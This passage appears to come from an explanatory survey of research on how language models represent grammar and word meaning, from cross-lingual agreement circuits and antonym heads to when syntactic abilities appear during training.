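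However, changing one feature was not always enough, and the researchers often had to set it far above its natural range, which sometimes made the model produce nonsense or repeat itself endlessly. Some features with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on the translations. The experiment shows that shared features can control a model's grammar, but it does not show that they work the same way at their normal values.

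How much two languages share inside a model seems to depend on their grammar. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, tested 29 languages in models from five families. They gave each model a verb and a pronoun, asked it to conjugate the verb, and swapped the output of one attention head at a time to map which heads mattered for each language. Languages whose verbs change with the subject had maps more like each other's than like those of languages whose verbs don't, such as Chinese. English verbs mostly change only in the third person singular ("she walks"), and in these cases the English map most resembled those of languages with fuller conjugations. The prompts resembled textbook exercises, so the models may process ordinary sentences differently.

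In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used more natural sentences. Across 15 languages and four models, they looked for directions that control verb agreement, the choice between "he" and "she", and displaced objects. Directions found in one language also worked in others, significantly better than in the control tests. One control replaced the verbs with unrelated words to check that the direction didn't simply change whichever word the researchers measured. For all three constructions, transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. Belonging to the same language family predicted transfer less reliably.

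These multilingual results come from quite different methods, which makes the general conclusion more credible than any single experiment would. The autoencoder evidence is the least secure because, as Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues point out, autoencoders also find seemingly interpretable features in untrained models, and retraining an autoencoder can produce a different set of features.

### What interventions can miss

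Interventions can underestimate a component if the model has a backup. Suppose two heads both carry the subject's number, and the later neurons respond fully to either one. Averaging either head's output alone would leave the verb unchanged, so each head would have a necessity of zero, although averaging both would remove the model's preference completely. Pythia-1B has at least one partial backup, a second head in layer 15 that also carries the subject's number and scores 14% when tested alone. Some neurons at the preposition carry the number too. Yao and colleagues left this head and these neurons out of their circuit, which they describe as one route rather than the complete mechanism.

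Interventions can also create activations that never occur naturally. The most active plural detector in Pythia-1B averages 3.55 for plural nouns and −0.11 for singular ones. The midpoint, 1.72, is typical of neither. Later layers may respond to such a value in unusual ways, so some of the measured effect could come from disruption instead of missing information. Swapping activations between two real sentences reduces this problem because each replacement value comes from ordinary processing, but it can still produce combinations of activations that no sentence would.

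Tests of directions found by probes have given mixed results. Agarwal and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which erasing the information found by a syntactic probe changed a model's behaviour predictably, but not consistently across models or probes.

Researchers have not causally tested most claims about grammar inside language models. Only 19% of the studies Graichen and colleagues reviewed used interventions, and most of the research is about English. Subject-verb agreement is unusually convenient to study because changing one word in the context changes the correct verb and little else. Graichen and colleagues found very little work of any kind on negation, ellipsis, displaced words or what a pronoun refers to.

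## Synonyms, opposites and categories inside trained models

"The water is hot" and "The water is cold" differ in one word and contradict each other. "Hot" and "cold" tend to get similar vectors because they share most of their contexts, as the theorem on embedding distance implies. Synonyms such as "happy" and "joyful" do too, so two words with similar vectors don't necessarily have the same meaning.

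*A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes an older method called counter-fitting, which adjusts trained embeddings by pushing opposites apart and pulling synonyms together. The method needs lists of synonyms and opposites that people have compiled in advance. Language models train without such lists, so if a model distinguishes synonyms from opposites, it must have learned the difference from text.

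### Distance and direction

Words can be related in several ways. One way to tell the relations apart is to take a true sentence and replace one word with the other:

| Relation | Example | Usual effect on a true sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | happy, joyful | It stays true |
| Antonymy | hot, cold | It becomes false |
| Category membership | beagle, dog | "She has a beagle" stays true with "dog", but "She has a dog" may become false with "beagle" |
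| Association | dog, leash | It stops making sense |

Linguists call "dog" a hypernym of "beagle", and "beagle" a hyponym of "dog". Two members of the same category, such as "bus" and "bicycle", are neither synonyms nor opposites, but they appear in many of the same contexts. A single distance between two words' vectors doesn't distinguish these relations. It is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which word is more general.

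A direction can separate words that distance can't. Suppose a model represents three words with these invented activations:

| Word | Activation | Cosine with "happy" |
|---|---|---|
| happy | (4, 4, 1) | 1 |
| sad | (4, 4, −1) | 0.94 |
| joyful | (5, 2, 1) | 0.92 |

"Happy" has a higher cosine with "sad" than with its synonym "joyful". Opposites usually share most of their properties ("happy" and "sad" are both adjectives for moods) and differ in one, which makes up only a small part of the cosine. But the third number in the vector is 1 for "happy" and "joyful" and −1 for "sad", so a neuron that uses only this number easily separates "sad" from the other two.

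Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, defined directions in the embeddings by pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel", and measured where other words fell along them. The words' positions correlated highly with people's ratings of the same words. But the directions were not independent. Three dimensions captured most of the variation along them, and shifting a word along one direction also shifted it along others, in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the directions.

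### Probing pairs of words

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested whether models represent the relation between two words. They drew 1,000 pairs from WordNet for each of four relations and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into three short prompts, such as "The word happy relates to sad", and averaged the model's activations over all the tokens. A linear probe then had to choose among the five labels, so guessing would score about 20%. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs. These are the probe's accuracies in the best layer for each relation:

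| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| Hyponym | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| Hypernym | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Synonym | 49% | 54% | 74% |
| Unrelated | 55% | 68% | 93% |

Antonyms were the easiest relation in all three models. Diera and Scherp call synonyms the hardest, but in Llama 3.1 that depends on the measure. Averaged over all layers, the probe scored lower on hypernyms (66%) than on synonyms (72%). It scored far lower on synonyms than on antonyms by both measures.

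The probe could tell the relations apart in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, but cosine similarity barely could, because the vectors converged until words were almost equally similar whatever their relation.

The probe was less successful at identifying which of two words named the category. When Diera and Scherp reversed the order of the words and expected the opposite label, accuracy in Llama 3.1 fell from 88% to 81% for hypernyms and from 89% to 65% for hyponyms. The probe was therefore partly detecting that one word belonged to the other's category, without distinguishing which was which.

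They also used sparse autoencoders to find features for each relation, choosing the 256 with the largest weights in the probe for Llama 3.1. Adding the antonym features to the activations for unrelated pairs raised the share that the probe classed as antonyms by 79 percentage points. Adding the synonym features raised the share classed as synonyms by 66 points. Removing the features changed the probe's label from correct to incorrect for 62% of antonym pairs but only 24% of synonym pairs. Randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect. In the two smaller models, the effects were weak or unstable.

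These interventions changed the probe's predictions, but Diera and Scherp did not test whether they changed the model's output. They chose the features by their weight in the probe, so the experiment measures how much of the signal a small set of features carries, not whether the model uses that signal when it generates text.

### Why opposites are easier to detect

Opposites share contexts and also appear together, in phrases such as "hot and cold". Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, measured this in 17.7 million sentences of American English. In every word class, at least 91% of antonym pairs occurred in the same sentence significantly more often than expected by chance, compared with 71% to 88% of synonym pairs. Noun antonyms were 15 words apart on average, compared with 25 for noun synonyms, and the more common antonym tended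 slightly to come first.

Antonymy links particular words as well as meanings, so "hot" is the opposite of "cold" but not of "chill". In the same study, the more common word of an antonym pair had one antonym on average, while the average for the other relations ranged from 1.7 to 6.7 partners. A model predicting the word after "hot and" can therefore lower its loss by computing an opposite.

Some attention heads appear to map words to their opposites. An undated forum post, *Antonym Heads Predict Semantic Opposites in Language Models*, examined how each head transforms the information it copies. For each of 108 common words, its author calculated which word on the list each head would promote most. The best head in Pythia-1B promoted the opposite for just over 60% of the words, and 11 of the 13 models tested had heads of this kind. The exceptions were Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, whose best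 heads promoted words of the same category, including both synonyms and opposites.

The strongest effect of these antonym heads' weights was to reverse certain directions without stretching them much, which suggests how the heads produce opposites. In the example above, reversing the third number turns "happy" into "sad" and leaves everything else unchanged. The author tried to confirm this explanation by manipulating the directions, but the results were inconclusive. Replacing a head's output with its average gave firmer evidence. In two of the four models tested, the head that scored best on opposites also mattered most for predicting lists of antonyms.

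Diera and Scherp put both words of a pair in one prompt, so their probe might partly have detected that the words often occur together in text, rather than how their meanings are related. Spelling could also have helped the probe, because WordNet's antonyms include pairs such as "ability" and "inability", which the filters they describe would not have removed.

### Words from separate sentences

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, removed the first of these shortcuts by taking the two words in each pair from different sentences. They used nouns from 352 articles in which people had labelled the sense of each content word. Their main test had 2.7 million pairs of tokens, covering six relations plus unrelated pairs. Another set of more than 6.8 million pairs linked words several steps apart in a hierarchy, such as "robin" and "animal".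 No word appeared in both training and test pairs, and they excluded synonym pairs that were forms of the same word, such as "bird" and "birds".

Their probe gave each relation r a score

z_r = wᵀ W_r v

where w and v are the vectors of the two words and W_r is a table of weights, one for every combination of a number in w with a number in v. The relation with the highest score was the probe's answer. Unlike a weighted sum, this formula can compare two words. Suppose the table for antonymy contains only a −1, for the third number of w with the third number of v. With the invented activations above, the score is −(1 × −1) = 1 for "happy" and "sad", and −(1 × 1) = −1 for "happy" and "joyful".

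The researchers tested three types of language model. ModernBERT fills in masked words, Llama 3.1 predicts the next word, and LLaDA is a diffusion model, which can use the text on both sides of a missing word. For comparison, they also tested fastText, a relative of word2vec that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of the probe's answers that were correct with the share of true cases it found. The researchers subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors, so zero means the model's probe did no better than the random one.

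| Relation of the second word to the first | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym (robin, bird) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Hyponym (bird, robin) | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Whole (leg, body) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Part (body, leg) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Synonym (coach, bus) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Antonym (day, night) | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
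| Unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

Llama 3.1 scored only 0.15 on antonyms, although Diera and Scherp's probe reached 98% on the same model. The two scores measure different things, and the later study had only 137 distinct pairs of opposite senses. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that having both words in one prompt matters a great deal. The model may detect that two words are opposites when it processes them together, without storing the relation in each word's vector.

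Scores for synonyms were low in every model. Llama 3.1 scored 0.27 on part-whole pairs, although the data contained slightly fewer of them than synonym pairs, so a shortage of examples can't explain the low synonym scores. Scores for categories were better but also limited. A probe trained only on direct pairs such as "robin" and "bird" did worse the more steps separated two words, and for Llama 3.1 it fell below the random control at nine steps.

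### Whether distribution is enough for synonymy

In the later study, Cao and colleagues found synonymy among the hardest relations to learn. If, as Harris suggested, words with almost identical environments are synonyms, synonymy ought to be the easiest relation for a learner that relies only on distribution. Cao and colleagues regard their result as possible evidence that a learner cannot acquire word senses purely from distribution, and they suggest that distribution is better for learning which words are related than which are similar.

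Another explanation is that true synonyms are rare, and words with nearly the same meaning can still occur in different phrases. We say "happy to help" but not "joyful to help". Calling two words synonyms therefore means choosing a cut-off on a gradual scale, and there is no particular reason for a model's cut-off to match WordNet's.

WordNet also counts two words as synonyms if they share a single sense, so "dog" and "heel" qualify because both can mean a contemptible man. Diera and Scherp drew their pairs at random and did not indicate the sense, so their synonyms may include pairs that few readers would recognise. This explanation works less well for the second study, which used labelled senses, unless the models' vectors failed to reflect the sense a word had in its sentence.

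A model might also use synonymy well without recording it as a relation. Training to predict the next word rewards a model for treating "oculist" and "eye-doctor" alike, but not for recording that two words in unrelated sentences are synonyms, which is what the probe tests for. Cao and colleagues make no claim about how well models perform tasks that require synonyms, and they accept that a more complex probe might find more. Their results are good evidence against a simple geometric picture in which a word's synonyms occupy their own region, but much weaker evidence against the idea that models learn word senses from text.

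### Word senses in context

Garcia (2021), in *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context*, studied whether a model's vectors reflect the right sense of an ambiguous word, such as "coach", which can mean a bus or a trainer. Garcia compared sets of three sentences containing the same ambiguous word, two of them using it in the same sense. BERT's vectors for the matching pair were the closest in 51 of 52 English cases.

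He then tested synonyms with sentences such as these:

- We're going to the airport by coach.
- We're going to the airport by bus.
- We're going to the airport by bicycle.

A model passed if its vectors for "coach" and "bus" were closer to each other than either was to its vector for "bicycle". BERT passed in only 30 of 68 English cases, while fastText, which ignores the sentence, passed in 39. Guessing would succeed in about 23. BERT separates the two senses of "coach" because its vectors depend on the surrounding words. Garcia concluded that they depend on those words so heavily that different words in similar sentences, such as "coach" and "bicycle", end up close together.

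Garcia's test is limited by its small sample and its reliance on closeness, a measure that later failed to reveal relations in Diera and Scherp's models. But Cao and colleagues also found that models differ in how much they draw on context. When they removed the information from either the word itself or its context, ModernBERT and LLaDA generally did worse without the context, while Llama 3.1 did worse without the word.

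*Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) tested newer models by comparing the vectors of sentences before and after replacing one word. In every model, an antonym turned the vector further than a synonym did, but still less than the researchers had expected for sentences with opposite meanings.

Paraphrases give more favourable evidence. The experiments on DeepSeek-V3 showed that a model can give similar vectors to whole sentences with the same meaning. It could do this even without a readable label for pairs of synonyms.

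### Meanings shared across languages

Translations are a useful test because "small" and the French "petit" are near-synonyms that rarely appear near the same words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published by Anthropic, studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Using a method related to sparse autoencoders, the researchers found one group of features for the request for an opposite, one for the idea of smallness, and one for the language of the prompt. The first two groups were largely the same in all three languages.

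The researchers then changed the features to see how the model's output changed. They suppressed the antonym features and activated features taken from an English prompt that asked for a synonym. The model produced a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat made it give the opposite of "hot", again in the prompt's language. Changing the language features changed the language of the answer.

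Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore has features that can make it produce synonyms, whether or not a probe could detect synonymy from a pair of words. However, the output switched only when the researchers raised these features to about four times their normal activation, and they used six times in the intervention. An explicit request for a synonym is also a special case, because a model could have learned to answer it partly from dictionaries and thesauruses in its training text. That text would still be distributional evidence in Harris's sense, because sentences about a word are among the environments in which the word appears.

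*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the analysis with individual neurons in Llama 3.1, using six adjectives in nine languages. Some neurons responded to a particular meaning, such as "hot", and others to the scale a word shares with its opposite, such as temperature. This shared scale would help explain why the vectors for "hot" and "cold" are close. The researchers found no single neuron for the relation "antonym", which fits the evidence that models compute opposites with several components.

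The Anthropic researchers also compared paragraphs with their translations to see how widely models share features across languages. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. But Jermyn and Gurnee later found in *Features & In-context learning* that this overlap rises with text length, so part of it may come from weak, accidental activations or from features unrelated to the meaning. The intervention results don't depend on this measure.

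Sparse autoencoders show a similar pattern across layers. In the one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found most of the features shared by nine to 15 languages in the early and middle layers. Features shared by fewer languages were more common in the middle and late layers. Brinkmann and colleagues found that languages can also share features for grammatical number, gender and tense.

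Shared features don't work equally well for all languages. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its translations, so English acted as a default. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models trained on text with different proportions of English. Given a prompt for the opposite of "men", the models used similar circuits in all five languages tested. Where they failed, a group of features linking men and women was missing. More languages had this group when the training text was more balanced, but even with only 20% English, the circuits remained weaker in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

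## When grammar and meaning appear during training

Tests on a finished model show what it has learned, but not when or in what order. In Pythia-1B, for example, the agreement circuit kept changing long after the model had learned agreement. To follow such changes, researchers use checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different steps of training. They can run any test that works on a finished model on each checkpoint and plot the results over time as a learning curve.

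Each Pythia model has 154 saved checkpoints. The first was saved before training, the next ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest at every thousandth step. Each step covers about two million tokens. The early checkpoints are close together because models change fastest at the start, and researchers can only date a change to within the gap between two checkpoints.

### What "emergence" means

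Researchers often say that grammar "emerges" in language models, which can mean three things. A test score may rise suddenly. Something inside the network may change suddenly, such as which words its attention heads focus on. Or the model may acquire structure that nobody specified. In this last sense, all the grammar in a language model is emergent, even if it develops gradually.

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, proposed a definition that combines these ideas. They call a capability emergent if it meets three conditions:

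- Performance jumps on a task that requires the capability.
- Performance on several tasks jumps at the same time.
- The jumps coincide with the model learning a regularity in the process that generated its data.

They tested the definition on an artificial language. A context-free grammar determined the order of word classes, and a second set of rules determined which words could go together, so that a man could walk but a telephone couldn't. A transformer learned to generate sentences, unscramble them, and build them from given words.

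The model's sentences were mostly grammatical within about 100 training steps. At around step 1,000, its grammar first reached its best level and it suddenly began to combine subjects, verbs and objects correctly. Its scores on the other two tasks jumped shortly afterwards. It didn't get better at matching nouns with suitable descriptions until about step 10,000. It then got 30–35% of these matches right, while memorising the pairs in its training data would have given at most about 20%.

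Lubana and colleagues explain the last stage with percolation theory, which describes how scattered links join into a network. A model that has processed "the lawyer walks", "the man walks" and "the man is tall" could infer that lawyers can be tall, because "walks" and "man" link "lawyer" to "tall". As random links accumulate, small clusters of words suddenly merge into one large cluster. With E nouns and K properties, this happens at about √(EK) links. Making K four times as large should therefore double the training time before the transition, and the experiments matched this prediction. But for unscrambling, the time grew as K^(3/2), so the same increase in K made it eight times as long, which the theory doesn't explain.

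### How a score can exaggerate a jump

A sudden rise in a score can also come from the way researchers calculate it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this objection to claims that larger models suddenly gain new abilities. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. Here are the results for an answer of ten tokens:

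| Probability of getting each token right | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The model improves by the same amount at each step, but the score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. When they rescored one family of models with a continuous measure, the jumps disappeared.

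Accuracy on minimal pairs can also rise steeply while the underlying probabilities change smoothly, because a model gets a pair right as soon as the grammatical sentence is even slightly more probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a threshold turns a smooth change into a steep one. Suppose the log-probability margins for a set of pairs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the average margin rises steadily from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, accuracy goes from 2% to 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%.

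But some jumps still appear with continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams with such measures, and performance still began to improve only once the model's prediction loss fell below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of a small model's output. Sudden learning therefore remains possible, but a jump in accuracy alone is weak evidence for it.

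### Syntactic attention in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known example of sudden grammatical learning. The researchers trained BERT from several random starting points and measured how closely its attention followed dependency trees. For each type of link, such as the one between a verb and its object, they chose the attention head that matched it best and counted how often that head's strongest attention connected a word to its correct partner.

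To locate sudden changes, they looked for the step t at which a curve f bends upwards most sharply, which is where

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest. For example, if a score is 0.20 at step 15,000, 0.22 at step 20,000 and 0.50 at step 25,000, the value at step 20,000 is 0.28 − 0.02 = 0.26.

BERT's prediction loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. At the start of this fall, attention between syntactically related words rose abruptly and then levelled off. Only afterwards did accuracy on BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge, begin to rise sharply. Both changes also appeared with continuous measures, so they can't be explained by Schaeffer's argument that discontinuous measures can make gradual improvement look sudden.

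This order suggests that the attention pattern made the grammatical ability possible, but both might have had another cause. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training loss to

prediction loss + λ Σ γ(i, j)

where γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between two syntactically linked words. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative one rewards it. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps.

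| Attention between syntactically linked words | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalising attention between linked words throughout training prevented the sudden rise in BLiMP accuracy. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because rewarding this attention raised the loss even more without lowering BLiMP accuracy. The penalised model still scored 67%, well above chance, so it learned a good deal of grammar in some other way. Because the penalty applied to all direct attention between linked words, and not only to attention in specialised heads, the result shows that BERT benefits from such attention but not that it needs specialised heads.

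Briefly penalizing syntactic attention slightly improved the model, though the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which models adopt at around step 6,000 if the penalty is still applied. When the penalty continued well beyond that point, the jump in syntactic attention never occurred.

The strength of syntactic attention also did not predict BLiMP accuracy across ordinary training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. A model may need a certain amount of this attention but gain little from more.

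### Whole classes before single words

A learner might acquire a construction by first storing examples, such as particular phrases with "give", and gradually generalising from them. Or it might begin with a broad category, such as verbs of giving, and later learn how individual verbs are used. Both accounts have supporters among researchers who study children. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) tested which one better describes GPT-2 small.

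They compared verbs that can appear before the same preposition. After "gave it to the", a person or group is likely, while after "went to the", a place is. For each verb, they averaged the model's next-word probabilities over many sentences from Wikipedia. They then compared every pair of verbs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

where P and Q are the two verbs' probabilities for each possible next word and M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is zero if the verbs lead to identical predictions. It changes smoothly, and there is no need to choose the correct answers in advance.

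In this invented example, only "family" or "airport" can come next:

| Stage | Probability of "family" after give / sell / go | D(give, sell) | D(give, go) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% / 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Early | 60% / 60% / 40% | 0 | 0.02 |
| Later | 90% / 70% / 10% | 0.03 | 0.37 |

This model separates giving from motion before it separates "give" from "sell". A learner that started from examples would separate "give" from "sell" first.

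GPT-2 small behaved like the model in the table. Verbs of giving and verbs of motion diverged about 50 steps before verbs within either class did. For two other classes, represented by "speak with" and "spray with", both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Differences between individual verbs never came first, and they continued to grow until the end of training.

For comparison, Jian and Manning built a simple example-first learner that counted the words occurring after each verb. In this learner, verbs of giving first became less alike, because each had occurred with different words, and became more alike only as the counts grew. This rules out the explanation that the text itself would make any learner start with classes. More sophisticated example-based learners might behave differently.

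The result fits Saxe and colleagues' theory that a network learns broad distinctions first because more of the data supports them. A network can therefore develop a bias toward general categories without any categories built in.

Different constructions also appeared in sequence. GPT-2 began to distinguish verbs that take an object from those that don't within the first 100 training steps, and later began to distinguish verbs of giving from verbs of motion. Relative clauses such as "the person that they sold the land to" came last, at about step 950 for verbs like "speak" and step 1,900 for verbs like "give". The sequence was the same in three training runs. Jian and Manning point out that it might simply reflect how common each construction is.

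Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, found evidence that seems to favour learning from examples. They trained small models for 2,000 steps and divided BLiMP's sentence pairs according to whether the critical phrase, such as "this sketch", occurred word for word in the training text. In five sets of pairs, accuracy reached 80% on the pairs with familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps before it did on the others. Random divisions of the same size rarely produced such a delay.

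However, a phrase counted as familiar if it occurred anywhere in those 2,000 steps, even if the model had not reached it yet. Phrases that occur in ordinary text also tend to contain more common words, so the delay may come from familiarity with the words as much as from memory of the phrases. The results also cover only five of BLiMP's 67 sets, because the model learned most sets too early or too late to measure a delay.

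The two findings are compatible. Jian and Manning measured when verbs of different classes begin to diverge, while Muckatira and colleagues measured when a model reliably makes the right choice. A model could learn a weak general tendency early and still need familiar words to apply it correctly.

### Meaning and sentence structure

Models also have to learn how grammar connects with meaning. In "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog", the dog does the biting, but it is the subject of only the first sentence. Linguists call the part that someone or something plays in an event its semantic role. In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas traced the circuits that handle these roles and found that 28 components accounted for 89–92% of the estimated effect. The circuits formed by gradual refinement during training.

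Probes detect the same kind of information earlier in training. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), which used different models, probe scores for semantic roles levelled off within the first 10 to 20 passes through the training data. As with the agreement circuit, information may become readable well before the circuit that uses it is complete, but testing this properly would require applying both methods to the same checkpoints.

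In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia-410M represents whole sentences. They paired sentences such as "The scientist discovered the formula" with restructured versions such as "The formula was discovered by the scientist". They averaged the last layer's activations over all the tokens in each sentence, then measured the distance between the two averages in each pair.

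They compared this distance with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average prediction loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the prediction is as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity fell steeply early in training and then changed little, while the distance between paired sentences kept growing, with a sharp rise at around step 64,000. The researchers conclude that this structural measure tracks reasoning test scores better than it tracks perplexity, and that reasoning may require structural information.

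The evidence for this conclusion is weak. It comes from one model, which improved only slightly on the reasoning tests, and any two quantities that rise late in training will correlate. Another passage of the paper links the distance more closely to next-word prediction, which contradicts the conclusion. The measure is also ambiguous, since doubling every activation would double the distance without changing how the model represents structure. The study supports the claim that activations keep changing after perplexity levels off more strongly than the claim that reasoning depends on syntax.

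### When models become less like human readers

More training generally improves a model's predictions, but it can also make them less like people's. People read unexpected words more slowly, and a model's surprisal for a word, which equals its prediction loss on that word, helps to predict how long they take. Researchers measure how much surprisal helps by predicting reading times from other properties of the words, then adding surprisal and calculating the improvement.

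The fit improves at first, then peaks and often declines. In Pythia models, it peaks after about two billion tokens, or step 1,000. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, suspected that a change in the attention heads caused this, rather than the amount of text. At about this point, some heads begin to follow syntactic links, as in BERT. Others become induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by making "B" more likely after "A B … A".

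Aoyama and Wilcox trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, which moved this transition to different points in training. The peak moved with it in three of four collections of reading times. The exception was MECO, in which other researchers had found errors. A model with no attention layers showed no decline.

Switching off individual heads after the transition did not consistently improve the fit to reading times. The researchers then trained models with the same kind of penalty as in the BERT study. Penalising syntactic attention usually improved the fit at the end of training but lowered BLiMP scores. Penalising the copying pattern of induction heads had mixed effects. In many cases the fit still declined somewhat, so the transition probably only partly explains the decline.

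Syntactic attention seems to help a model with grammar but make its predictions less like a human reader's. Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that after the transition, models memorise rare words and use distant context better than people do.

### How consistent the timing is

Retraining a model from different random weights, with the text in a different order, shows whether its learning curve was due to chance. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) did this nine times for each of five small Pythia models in *PolyPythias*, giving ten runs per size. Probes for word classes, dependency links, names, topics and other properties began to improve at around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The curves were nearly the same for all sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99.

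Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, and both had sudden increases in prediction loss. Agreement between runs on multiple-choice questions settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, so models with similar training curves and accuracy still often gave different answers.

The date of learning depends much more on the measure than on the run. These results all come from Pythia models trained on the same collection of text:

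| Measure | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gender agreement on BLiMP starts to improve | 100–1,000 | van der Wal and colleagues |
| Fit to reading times peaks | about 1,000 | Aoyama and Wilcox |
| Models choose the right verb form reliably | by 2,000 | Yao and colleagues |
| Linguistic probes level off | about 10,000 | van der Wal and colleagues |
| The main agreement head changes in Pythia-1B | 8,000–18,000 | Yao and colleagues |
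| Distance between restructured sentences rises sharply | about 64,000 | Chen, Miller and colleagues |

The order in which models acquire abilities is more consistent than the timing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that various skills appeared in much the same order in several model families with 410 million to 13 billion weights, even when the models had learned from different text. In *CxMP* (2026), two OLMo 2 models got about 80% of the BLiMP grammar test right after about 50 billion tokens and improved little after that, while their grasp of what constructions mean kept developing for much longer.

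Models generally learn common, local patterns of both grammar and meaning before rare or long-distance ones, rather than learning grammar first and meaning second. GPT-2 small learned the difference between verbs of giving and verbs of motion, which is partly one of meaning, before it learned relative clauses, which are purely grammatical. In Pythia, the probes for syntax and topic improved over the same period. Tokenisation also matters. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) found that learning to recognise words was closely tied to learning syntax in models that read parts of words, but much less so in models that read single characters.

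Averages over a whole benchmark also hide irregular learning curves. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) plotted each of BLiMP's 67 sets separately for a small GPT-2. On some sets the model ended up well below chance. On one, which tests sentences such as "It's herself that Karen criticised", accuracy rose early and then gradually fell. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), a small model trained on conversations passed 60% on an additional set of grammar tests after about seven million tokens and then got worse. Models can therefore lose grammatical knowledge during training, perhaps when they adopt a pattern that works for most text but not for the test sentences.

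Some apparent milestones may come from the training schedule. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the weights, towards the end of training. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) found that the semantic structure of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI differed between checkpoints while the learning rate was high and settled as the rate fell to zero. In the Pythia models, how fast representations changed also roughly followed the learning rate. A representation may therefore stop changing before it reaches its best form, because the updates have become too small to alter it.

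When a model learns a construction such as the relative clause late in training, checkpoints also can't show whether the construction is hard to learn or the model had processed too few examples until then. To find out, researchers have to change how often the construction occurs in the training text.

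## Experiments that change the training text

When a trained model handles a rare construction correctly, it may be generalising from other sentences or recalling similar examples from its training text. Tests on that model alone rarely show which, but retraining can. Researchers delete every example of the construction from the training text, train a new model from random weights on what remains, and test it on the construction. Because the new model has no examples to recall, any success must come from other sentences, together with the model's inductive biases, which are its tendencies to generalise in one way when the data allow several.

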